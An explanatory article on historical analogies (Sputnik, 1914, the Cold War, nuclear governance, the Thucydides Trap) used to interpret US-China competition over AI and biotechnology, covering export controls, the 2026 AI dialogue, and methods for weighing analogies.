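# Historical analogies for great-power competition over advanced AI and biotechnology

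## The rivalry and the terms used to describe it

Great-power competition over advanced AI and biotechnology is the contest, chiefly between the United States and China, to develop these technologies, profit from them and limit what a rival can do with them. Politicians and scholars often explain it by comparing it with the rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914, the failure of the peace between the world wars, the nuclear Cold War, or the spread of steam and electricity. Each comparison is a *historical analogy*, an inference that because a past case resembles a present one in some respects, it will resemble it in others. The choice of analogy matters in practice because a government that expects another 1914 will prepare very differently from one that expects another age of electrification.

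### DeepSeek and Sputnik

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek reported test results close to those of o1, a model of the same type from the American company OpenAI, and let anyone download R1 for free. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and politicians in Washington took up the phrase.

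The comparison has four parts. Its *source case*, the past episode that supplies the lesson, is the Soviet launch of the first artificial satellite in October 1957, which alarmed Americans and led their government to spend heavily on science and missiles. Its *target case*, the present situation to which people apply the lesson, is the release of R1. The claimed likeness is that a rival Americans had thought was safely behind suddenly and publicly showed that it was close. The inferred lesson is that the United States should respond as it did after 1957, with a national effort to regain the lead.

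R1 came as a surprise, as Sputnik had, but the two events differ in many other ways. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, whereas OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, four months before R1 appeared. The Soviet government launched Sputnik on a military rocket and kept the design secret. DeepSeek is a private firm that used Nvidia chips and released R1 for anyone to download, and Microsoft was offering the model to its own customers within ten days. People who accepted the comparison also disagreed about its lesson. Some concluded that American export controls on chips had failed, some that the controls should be tighter, and others that American AI companies needed less regulation.

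### The vocabulary

A *great power* is a state able to contend militarily and economically with any other state, and *polarity* is the number of great powers in the international system. A system with one great power is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with three or more is multipolar. Europe in 1914 was multipolar. The international system during the Cold War was bipolar because the United States and the Soviet Union were far more powerful than any other state.

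An *arms race* is a competitive build-up of military capability in which each rival reacts to the other and builds faster than it otherwise would. Britain and Germany ran one before 1914, when each took account of the other's shipbuilding in planning its battleships. Two states that arm heavily for unconnected reasons are not in an arms race. Before the First World War people spoke of "competition in armaments". Dictionaries date "arms race" to around 1930, in British writing about naval building. The Cold War made the term common, and by the late 2010s journalists and officials were applying it to AI. Whether the contest over AI meets the definition is an open question, because companies may be spending as they do for commercial reasons alone.

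*Technology race* is a broader term for a competition to develop or adopt a technology first, whether or not it is a weapon. In April 2019, for instance, South Korean telephone companies brought forward the launch of their 5G networks and beat the American company Verizon by about two hours.

In 1950, the political scientist John Herz coined the term *security dilemma* for a situation in which one state's defensive measures make its rival less secure and provoke a response. If one nuclear power builds a missile shield, its rival may fear for its ability to retaliate and build more missiles, leaving the first state no safer than before.

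A *norm* is a shared expectation about what states may and may not do, whether or not it is written into a treaty. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no nuclear power has joined a treaty that forbids such use outright.

A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across the economy and whose benefits come from wide adoption. Electricity is the usual example, because the few electric motors in use in the 1880s changed little, and countries could produce more only once most factories had them. Many economists put AI in this class. AI and biotechnology are also *dual-use*, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, the methods that help one laboratory design a vaccine would help another alter a pathogen.

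### Who has frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, and private companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Meta and xAI. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which publish the weights of many of their models, the numerical settings that let anyone run a copy. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap in capability between American and Chinese models is roughly the gap between closed and open ones.

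Estimates of that distance differ. In September 2026, President Donald Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and added that some people said two, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was explaining why he did not want to share American technology with China, which gave him a reason to make the lead sound large. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated from its index of test scores that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four months to fourteen. Epoch's method covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss any lead that American companies keep in-house, and its figure is now most of a year old. The two estimates support nothing more precise than a lag of somewhere between half a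 year and a year and a half.

The gap is wider in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, thinks Chinese firms trying to build their own range of AI chips are "probably many years behind". He too speaks for one side, but Chinese companies have plainly felt the shortage. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, the latest American restrictions have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was training the next generation of its Qwen model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from China's Huawei. Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than Chinese chips partly because their developers have also had American hardware, some bought legally, some rented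 in foreign data centres and some smuggled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place.

### Who leads in biotechnology

Countries have different strengths in biotechnology, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale. The United States is strongest in discovering new kinds of drugs, in the venture capital that funds this work and, together with the London-based laboratory Google DeepMind, in AI tools that predict and design proteins. China is strongest in working quickly and on a large scale in contract research and manufacturing, early clinical trials, and the production of drug ingredients. In a 2024 survey of 124 companies by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the American industry's trade body, 79 percent had at least one contract or product with a manufacturer in China or under Chinese ownership.

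Chinese firms have also moved from copying to inventing. By 2024 they supplied roughly three in ten of the experimental drugs that large pharmaceutical companies licensed from outside. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress created, warned in April 2025 that China was close to dominance in the field and that the United States had about three years to respond. There is little doubt that China is gaining ground, but the commission was also asking Congress for at least $15 billion, so its deadline is better read as advocacy than as a measurement.

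Other countries matter more in biotechnology than in frontier AI. Switzerland, Denmark, Germany and Britain have leading research-based drug companies, and India is one of the largest makers of vaccines and generic medicines.

### Two counts of the powers

Russia has no frontier AI company, but its arsenal and army, unlike its computing industry, give it a place in great-power talks on security. When leaders of Pacific economies met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also held a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) described the meeting as unprecedented and listed nuclear arms, Ukraine and the Middle East among the expected subjects.

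People who call the present system of states multipolar count Russia as a great power, and often India or the European Union as well. Under the strict definition, Russia is a doubtful case because its economy is less than a tenth the size of the American one at market exchange rates, and only the United States and China might qualify. Frontier AI is close to bipolar on either count, but it also depends on suppliers elsewhere that neither country can easily replace: TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. An analogy chosen for its number of great powers may therefore fit the diplomacy but not the technology, or the other way round.

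### Export controls

The US government first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, citing national security, and has widened the rules repeatedly. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, as CNA reported in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The policy is to keep China some way behind without cutting it off. Chinese buyers can obtain Nvidia's H200 under licence, though Bessent says they have ordered few, and Trump has suggested that the newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

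China's leverage lies in raw materials. In December 2024 its government banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. China added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and broader controls in October. After Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, the Chinese government suspended measures for a year. It has since extended the suspension of the ban to 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, pointed out that the control regime remains in place, with exporters still needing licences and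 sales to the US military still forbidden. The Chinese government has also proposed export controls on AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

This sequence resembles a security dilemma, since each government presents its restrictions as protection and several rounds have drawn a response. It also resembles ordinary bargaining, in which both sides hold something the other needs and trade it for tariff relief. The suspensions support the bargaining interpretation, because a government that considered the minerals ban vital to its safety would be unlikely to suspend it for two months at a time.

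Controls on biotechnology are fewer and more recent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for some advanced laboratory instruments that produce large amounts of biological data. Two months later China barred the American company Illumina from selling its gene sequencers there. In December 2025 Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal money for work that relies on biotechnology suppliers the government considers a security risk.

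### The AI dialogue of 2026

Alongside these restrictions, the two governments have begun to talk about AI. Their officials had met on the subject once before, in Geneva in May 2024, without lasting result. Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials who negotiate tariffs are therefore also responsible for the AI safety talks, which a breakdown of the trade truce could disrupt.

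The two governments formalized the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, but they gave it different names. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. The American text is substantively the same but uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it suggests something fake. The clause does not require either government to limit or delay any system, and Trump said the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

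Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. In the speech, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November added little to this in writing. According to the official account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese readout included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The readout did not mention chips,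 the most contentious subject that week.

After the talks, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks contains this, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It therefore lacks *verification*, a way for parties to an agreement to check that the others comply. In November 2024 the White House recorded a narrower agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding would be much broader, but the only public evidence for it is Bessent's account of the conversation.

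The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the US–China AI dialogue was scheduled for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks address what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The trade truce on which the talks depend expires on 10 January 2027.

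## How analysts draw historical comparisons

Historical comparisons range from a politician's remark that a new AI model is another Sputnik to a scholar's count of wars over five centuries. In the stricter methods, the analyst states a rule for choosing past cases before drawing a lesson from them, so others can see where the comparison goes wrong. These methods also need more cases, but few past rivalries resemble the present one.

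### The single parallel

The loosest method compares the present with a single past event. A speaker picks an event the audience already knows, points out a similarity and relies on what people remember for the rest of the argument. This is a quick way to explain why something matters, and it can alert people to a danger they had overlooked. But a single event can't show which of its many features caused the outcome. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* says this weakness is the same whether someone is choosing a restaurant for a date or deciding whether to invade Iraq.

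One case can be enough to support a warning when people understand its cause. Regulators will ground a type of aircraft after a single crash if investigators have found a fault in the design. But historians still disagree about what caused the First World War, so a warning based on 1914 alone depends on which historian's explanation the speaker uses. Speakers can also choose whichever episode suits them. Vladimir Putin has invoked the appeasement of Hitler to justify his war in Ukraine, and Volodymyr Zelensky has replied with analogies of his own, as History News Network noted.

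### Khong's six tasks

In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong argued that leaders use analogies to make decisions, not just to justify them afterwards. He studied the American intervention in Vietnam through interviews with senior officials and declassified records. In his account, a leader uses an analogy to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a possible response. The leader then uses it to evaluate that response by its chance of success, its morality and its dangers.

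In the summer of 1965 South Vietnam was close to losing a war against communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam, and President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send a large American army. Two comparisons came up repeatedly. One was Korea, where the United States had led the force that repelled North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The other was Munich, where Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and a world war had followed within a year.

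| Task | Lesson from Korea | Lesson from Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | The North is attacking the South; this is not a civil war | An expansionist power is testing its opponents |
| Judge the stakes | Communist gains elsewhere in Asia | A larger war later |
| Suggest a response | Send American troops | Make no concessions |
| Estimate the chance of success | Good, since South Korea survived | Good, if resistance comes early |
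| Judge the morality | Defending a victim of invasion is right | Abandoning a small country is wrong |
| Identify the dangers | China may enter the war | The danger lies in doing nothing |

Munich gave Johnson a reason to fight but little guidance on how. On 28 July he announced that American forces would grow from 75,000 to 125,000, and told reporters that Munich had shown how success feeds an aggressor's appetite. He had rejected both withdrawal and the much heavier bombing that some of his generals wanted. Khong traces this middle course to Korea, where Chinese armies had entered the war in late 1950 as American troops approached China's border. Someone who only wanted a slogan for intervention would not have needed that detail, so the close match between the Korean analogy and the option Johnson chose is good evidence for Khong's view. It is not conclusive, because Johnson could have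 feared China without thinking of Korea, and he had domestic reasons to avoid both a defeat and a full mobilization.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, listed the differences between Korea and Vietnam in an October 1964 memorandum. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, many allies and a stable government to defend against an open invasion. It had none of these advantages in Vietnam. Ball thought the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam in 1954, was the better guide. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent President Johnson a memorandum explaining why the United States was not in France's position. Johnson's advisers were able to look for differences, but they did so more willingly with the comparison they disliked. Khong, drawing on cognitive psychology, argued that this is normal because people pick analogies by surface resemblance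 and then hold on to them against contrary evidence.

### Neustadt and May's procedure

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, designed a routine to counter this habit. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advised officials to sort what they believe about the present into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed before listing how it resembles and differs from any past case that has come to mind. Officials should also trace the issue back to its beginning, since a problem often looks different once people know how it arose.

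One of Neustadt and May's examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. Doctors knew that a new influenza virus had infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and that one had died, but not whether the virus would spread beyond the base or how severe it would be. Many officials presumed that it resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed more than half a million Americans. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The government stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and there were reports that some had developed a paralysing illness. No pandemic occurred. Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised the government, had asked beforehand what new evidence would persuade his colleagues to change course. Neustadt and May recommended asking "Alexander's question" about every important presumption.

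The routine of sorting what is known, unclear and presumed is easy to apply to AI. The American government is known to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The size of the American lead is unclear. Many people presume that the first country to build much more capable systems will gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. To answer Alexander's question, they would have to say what would change their minds, such as a series of breakthroughs that rivals matched within months. Analogies with the atomic bomb often depend on this presumption, and analysts who skip the sorting may treat it as a fact.

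However, two officials can follow this procedure, agree on every likeness and difference, and still disagree about which ones matter. To settle that, they need to know what caused the past outcome, which usually requires studying more than one case.

### Structured, focused comparison

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, developed a method for comparing historical cases in the 1970s, and he and Andrew Bennett set it out fully in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005). The researcher first defines a class of events, such as attempts by rivals to limit a new weapon, and chooses cases from it, preferably some that succeeded and some that failed. The researcher writes a list of general questions and answers each one for every case. George and Bennett call the comparison *structured* because the questions stay the same, and *focused* because they cover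 only the aspects of each case relevant to the research problem. Within each case, the researcher also looks for documents or testimony that link the supposed cause to the outcome, since two things can occur together without one causing the other.

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works, including Jeffrey Ding's 2024 research on nuclear safety. Ding compared American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including efforts that failed. He found that simple devices were easier to share. With complex ones, engineers had to work closely together and risked revealing secrets, so the two governments needed more trust. A single success or failure would not have revealed that pattern. Negotiators who are considering sharing an AI safety method can use the finding by checking how much of their own system they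 would have to reveal to explain it.

Michael Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a report for the American research institute RAND, compares how governments and industry managed nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer draws attention to the value of agreed norms, the difference between governing physical and non-physical things, and the joint role of public and private bodies. The difference between physical and non-physical things is the most useful for AI. Inspectors can weigh and track uranium, whereas encryption software spread abroad despite American export controls, which the government largely dropped by 2000. AI involves both physical chips and model weights, which are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. An analyst who studied only the nuclear case could easily miss the difficulty of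 controlling the weights.

Genetic engineering, one of the four technologies Vermeer compares, is part of biotechnology's own history, so people who study biotechnology can use its rules as precedent and need much less analogy. For both AI and biotechnology, though, four technologies are too few to isolate what makes government control succeed. Nuclear technology differs from encryption in being physical, but also in its cost, its military importance and the role of the state. Any of these differences could explain why governments controlled it more successfully.

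### Counting a reference class

The strictest method replaces chosen examples with a *reference class*, a set of past cases selected by a stated rule, and counts how often an outcome occurred in them to estimate how likely it is now. The best-known such count concerns the "Thucydides Trap", a term popularized by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. Thucydides wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war between them inevitable. In the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), Allison's team listed sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. The exceptions were Spain's challenge to Portugal, the American challenge to Britain, the Cold War, and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990.

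According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the center's team searched standard histories for every rivalry since 1500 between a rising power and an established one, rather than a sample. It defined war as a military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. It set no comparable threshold for a "rise", because scholars have no agreed measure of national power.

Twelve in sixteen is 75 percent, but so few cases leave a wide margin for chance. Suppose that every rivalry had the same underlying probability of war, *p*, and that the outcome of one had no influence on another. A common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every value of *p* that is reasonably compatible with the record:

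|12/16 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/16)

Values from about 51 to 90 percent satisfy this condition. A fair coin would land heads at least twelve times in sixteen tosses only about 4 percent of the time, so on these assumptions the record suggests that war is more likely than not.

But the sixteen rivalries were not independent of one another. The Second World War accounts for two of the twelve wars, one for Germany and one for Japan. Two of the sixteenth-century cases are linked because France sought the Ottoman Empire's help against the Hapsburgs. Germany is the rising power in four cases. The team also counted four wars between Britain and France as one case, and Japan's wars with China and Russia as another. Linked cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

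Critics have focused on the choice of cases. Rosemary Foot of Oxford, writing in Van Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable*, pointed out that the list omits Japan's economic challenge to the United States from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. In 1990, 68 percent of Americans considered this a greater threat than the Soviet military, yet the two countries renewed their alliance. Richard Hanania's *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (2021) added the fourteen further cases that Allison's team was considering, only seven of which had ended in war. Students and faculty at New York University repeated the exercise with the same literature. They excluded dynastic and religious rivalries as poor guides to the United States and China, which left eighteen cases, twelve of which ended in war.

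The table applies the same formula to each version. Its last row contains only rivalries in which a new weapon was central.

| Cases counted | Wars | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's sixteen | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| The same, plus Japan's economic challenge | 12 of 17 | 71% | 47–87% |
| The same sixteen, minus two dynastic rivalries | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| New York replication, minus dynastic and religious rivalries | 12 of 18 | 67% | 44–84% |
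| Allison's sixteen plus fourteen candidates | 19 of 30 | 63% | 46–78% |
| Cases from the later twentieth century onward, from the list of thirty | 1 of 7 | 14% | 3–51% |
| Rivalries centred on a new weapon | 1 of 2 | 50% | 9–91% |

Most of the changes leave the share of wars between 63 and 75 percent, so Allison's critics have not shown that such rivalries were usually peaceful. His result is still fragile, because adding Japan alone brings the lower limit below one half. The date of the rivalry makes the largest difference. Hanania suggests possible reasons why rivalries have been more peaceful since the mid-twentieth century, including nuclear weapons, greater wealth and better intelligence about rivals. Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations, and at least one was likely to stay peaceful because Germany, Britain and France were already allies in NATO.

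Allison's team included only states that were already antagonists in its list, which Hanania compares to picking the most aggressive men in a bar and then recording how often they fight. A government cannot use such a list to predict whether a neighbour's economic growth will lead to war. The list is more relevant to a government that already has a rival, as the United States and China both do. But to show that a change in relative power makes war more likely, Allison would also need to count how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. In early modern Europe they fought often. Some rivalries on the list lasted a few decades and the one between the Ottomans and the Hapsburgs lasted nearly two centuries, so 75 percent is not the chance of war in the next ten years or any other fixed period.

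Allison agrees that his list is too small to support general laws or statistical analysis, and says he meant only to explore a phenomenon. But in 2015 he wrote that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not", which Hanania quotes against him. That is a statistical claim, so it is fair to judge it by statistical standards. Power transition theory, an older school of research, is more careful because it treats a rising state's dissatisfaction with the existing order as a separate condition for war. Even its defenders concede that they have not fully worked out how to measure dissatisfaction, according to DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) in *Roundtable XII-2*.

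The count provides the least evidence about competition over new technology, the kind most relevant to AI and biotechnology. Allison's team gave each rivalry a domain, such as "land power in Europe" or "global empire and trade", and none of the domains is a technology. New technology appears in several of the case histories, including Portuguese navigation and Prussian railways, but a race to build new weapons is central in only two, the naval race between Britain and Germany and the nuclear contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. One ended in war and the other did not, which is compatible with almost any probability of war. Because both races were over weapons, they are also weak evidence about a technology that companies sell to the public.

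### What 43 works took from nuclear history

When cases are this scarce, an analogy may still be useful for something other than prediction, as Hatz argues about the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history or strategy. She excluded those that made no recommendations, engaged too little with a nuclear case, or only argued for extending existing law to AI weapons.

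She sorted the 43 works into four problem areas. Some cover the early years of a powerful technology, including how physicists tried to keep fission research secret and why American plans for international control failed after 1945. Others concern international security, including deterrence and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. A third group proposes institutions and treaties, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The newest group covers domestic safety regulation and draws on the licensing of nuclear power stations and the law on who pays after an accident.

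Many critics reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology because AI is software with thousands of civilian uses, developed mostly by private companies. Hatz replies that analysts can draw concepts, warnings and policy ideas from the nuclear comparison even when the two technologies are not closely alike. Her claim holds better for some of these purposes than for others.

Historical comparison is strongest as a source of policy ideas. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The plan may suggest a similar body for AI chips, and that idea can be judged on its merits regardless of where it came from. The plan is weaker evidence that governments would accept such a body, because officials took it seriously in the shock that followed Hiroshima. Anyone who cites it as proof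 that governments will consider giving up control must also show that a similar shock has occurred or is likely.

Analysts can also easily borrow a concept from a past case, but the conclusions attached to it are harder to carry over. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states refrain from seeking dominance through AI because rivals could sabotage their projects. The nuclear idea helps to explain the proposal, but it gives no reason to expect the same stability unless rivals can detect an AI project and disable it in time. That condition is a close similarity of the kind Hatz says these uses can do without. A concept can also be useful without relying on the historical case. Stafford and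 colleagues (2022) combined the security dilemma with economists' models of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. That result depends on the model's assumptions, which other researchers can check directly.

Analysts draw some warnings from similarities between past and present cases, and others from differences. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American dominance, and that rivals will reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Their warning applies only if they are right about Soviet motives and if China's government would reason in the same way. Analysts can draw a warning from a difference when a nuclear policy succeeded because of something AI lacks. For example, nuclear inspectors rely on the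 physical traces of uranium, so an analyst can predict that the same methods will fail on software. The analyst still has to know why the policy worked.

Hatz's review shows what researchers use the analogy for, but not how often it helps. She excluded works that made no recommendations, so an author who studied nuclear history and concluded that it offered no guidance might not appear among the 43. She also did not test whether the researchers' lessons improved any decision. She acknowledges that nuclear history happened only once, that nobody can observe how it would have gone otherwise, and that AI may change faster than researchers can find the right precedent.

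Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024) give a good example of careful comparison when they examine the analogy between chips and uranium. Both are physical inputs, and advanced chips come from a small number of suppliers, so controlling the supply can limit who builds the most powerful systems. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a finished model can leak in a way that has no nuclear equivalent. Chip controls may slow a rival's training runs, but they cannot recall a model after someone has copied its weights.

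## The view that today resembles Europe before 1914

Odd Arne Westad, a Yale historian best known for his work on the Cold War, thinks the Cold War is the wrong comparison for the present. In *The Coming Storm* (2026), he compares today's great powers with those of Europe between German unification in 1871 and the start of the First World War. That period covers more than forty years, so the comparison does not imply that the world is about to go to war. Pearson, in *Warning Without Remedy*, suggests that on Westad's own terms the present may be closer to 1890 than to 1912.

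### Westad's case

Westad begins his comparison with the number of great powers. In the book's introduction, *Warnings from History* (2026), he describes several competing today for dominance in their regions and in fields such as nuclear technology, AI and space exploration. Europe before 1914 also had several great powers. In both periods, nationalism grew, many people decided that globalization had not worked for them, and politicians offered tariffs as the answer.

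His British example is Joseph Chamberlain, a businessman turned politician whom he compares with Donald Trump. Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs from 1903, but voters rejected them in the 1906 election, and Britain still had free trade when the war began. The Globalist's *2026 Looks Awfully Like 1914* (2026), a summary of the book, therefore overstates the comparison when it says that Britain resorted to protectionism. The two men made similar arguments, but their governments did not act alike.

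Westad also thinks the powers before 1914 let separate complaints merge into one quarrel. Each side took a dispute about trade or a colony as further proof of the other's hostility, which made the dispute harder to settle. He sees the same habit in Washington and Beijing, where officials treat naval policy, alliances, trade and technology as evidence of a single aggressive plan.

Westad writes that before 1914 people expected battleships, long-range artillery and aircraft to prevent war by making it too destructive. He fears that nuclear weapons will also fail to prevent war, because deterrence may have worked between two superpowers but is less reliable among many. Armies before 1914 had also prepared to attack quickly in a crisis. In her review of Westad's book in Kritik Bakis' *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* (2026), Elizabeth Samet of West Point highlights his point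 that these plans contradicted diplomats' efforts to deter and reassure.

Fear of decline made some leaders more willing to fight. By 1910 some German planners believed their country was as strong as it would ever be relative to its rivals, so a war would be easier to win sooner than later. Westad reports similar talk in Beijing in *Trump, Xi, and the Specter of 1914* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). China's economic growth has fallen from more than 10 percent in 2010 to between 2 and 3 percent in 2024, by some estimates, and its population has begun to shrink.

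His evidence on public opinion is weaker. He cites polls in which two in five Americans expect war with China within five years and three-quarters of French and German people view China unfavourably, and says suspicion was much lower before 1914. But nobody polled national populations then, so he has numbers for only one side of the comparison.

Westad calls *The Coming Storm* a warning and not a prophecy. But he also made a conditional forecast, telling keenon that a great-power war is "more likely than not" in the foreseeable future if present trends continue.

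### Which state plays which part

| Before 1914 | Today | The likeness Westad sees |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | United States | A leading power in relative decline, losing faith in the economic system it built |
| Germany | China | A fast-growing industrial state that wants to lead its region and thinks others are holding it back |
| Austria-Hungary | Russia | A declining empire in conflict with its neighbours and tied to a stronger ally |
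| France | India | A "touchy great power" |
| Alsace, Bosnia and Belgium | Taiwan | A place where a local conflict could draw in the great powers |

The Lowy Institute's *In the mirror of the future* compares India to France. In a Stimson Center interview, *Arne Westad* (2026), Westad also compares India to Russia, because some people in Beijing fear India's future strength as German leaders feared Russia's. The two comparisons suggest different dangers, since France wanted to recover territory it had lost to Germany, while Russia's growth tempted Germany to fight early.

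The interviewer, Peter Slezkine, asked why China should not be compared to the United States of 1900, another rising industrial power that Britain accommodated without a war. Westad answered that an ocean separated the United States from Europe's disputes, whereas Taiwan, Korea and the South China Sea are all close to China. This is a good reason to expect more friction, but it applies mainly to China. The United States today is as far from those disputes as it was from Europe's in 1914, and could in principle withdraw from them, which Britain could not do in Europe. Westad accepts the difference but thinks a sudden American withdrawal would tempt China to use force.

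He told Stimson that he wrote the book out of "sheer irritation" with talk of a new Cold War. He rejects that comparison because the Cold War had two dominant powers, each with its own economic system and an ideology that shaped much of its behavior. There are more rivals today, and they trade within one market economy and disagree less about ideology.

### AI and other sensitive technologies

Westad lists limiting arms races in sensitive technologies as one step that would make war less likely. He treats pandemics separately, as a subject on which the powers should cooperate, along with climate and space. This division would put AI weapons and defence against disease under different kinds of agreement, although biotechnology can also be used to make weapons.

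Westad's argument about AI is mostly about speed. In 1870 Prussia used railways to bring a large army to the French border before France was ready, and other general staffs concluded that whoever mobilized first would have the advantage. By 1914 Germany's war plan required an attack through Belgium within days of mobilization, which left diplomats little time. Samet reports Westad's view that AI-driven targeting and autonomous weapons will "put tremendous pressure on political decision-making" in a future crisis. *Blundering to Armageddon* (2026), another review, suggests that AI and nuclear weapons could cut the time for diplomacy from weeks to minutes. *The Lamps Are Going Out*, in the Claremont Review of Books, compares the danger to the sudden market crashes that trading algorithms have caused.

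The railway comparison holds only if AI gives a large advantage to the side that strikes first, which it may or may not do. Speed was dangerous in 1914 because an army that assembled first could defeat one that was still assembling. Faster analysis would create the same pressure to act first if it let one side find and destroy the other's missiles or disable its command networks in a first strike. If both sides' forces could survive such a strike, leaders could safely wait, even with faster analysis.

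Westad also sees technology as a source of grievance. In Foreign Affairs, he writes that Germany before 1914 used subsidies, forced technology transfers and state-led industrial espionage to catch up, and that China now does the same on a larger scale. He thinks American export controls and similar measures have achieved little besides angering the Chinese, who may conclude that the United States wants to stop their economy from growing. He would restrict technology exchanges only for clear and demonstrable national security reasons.

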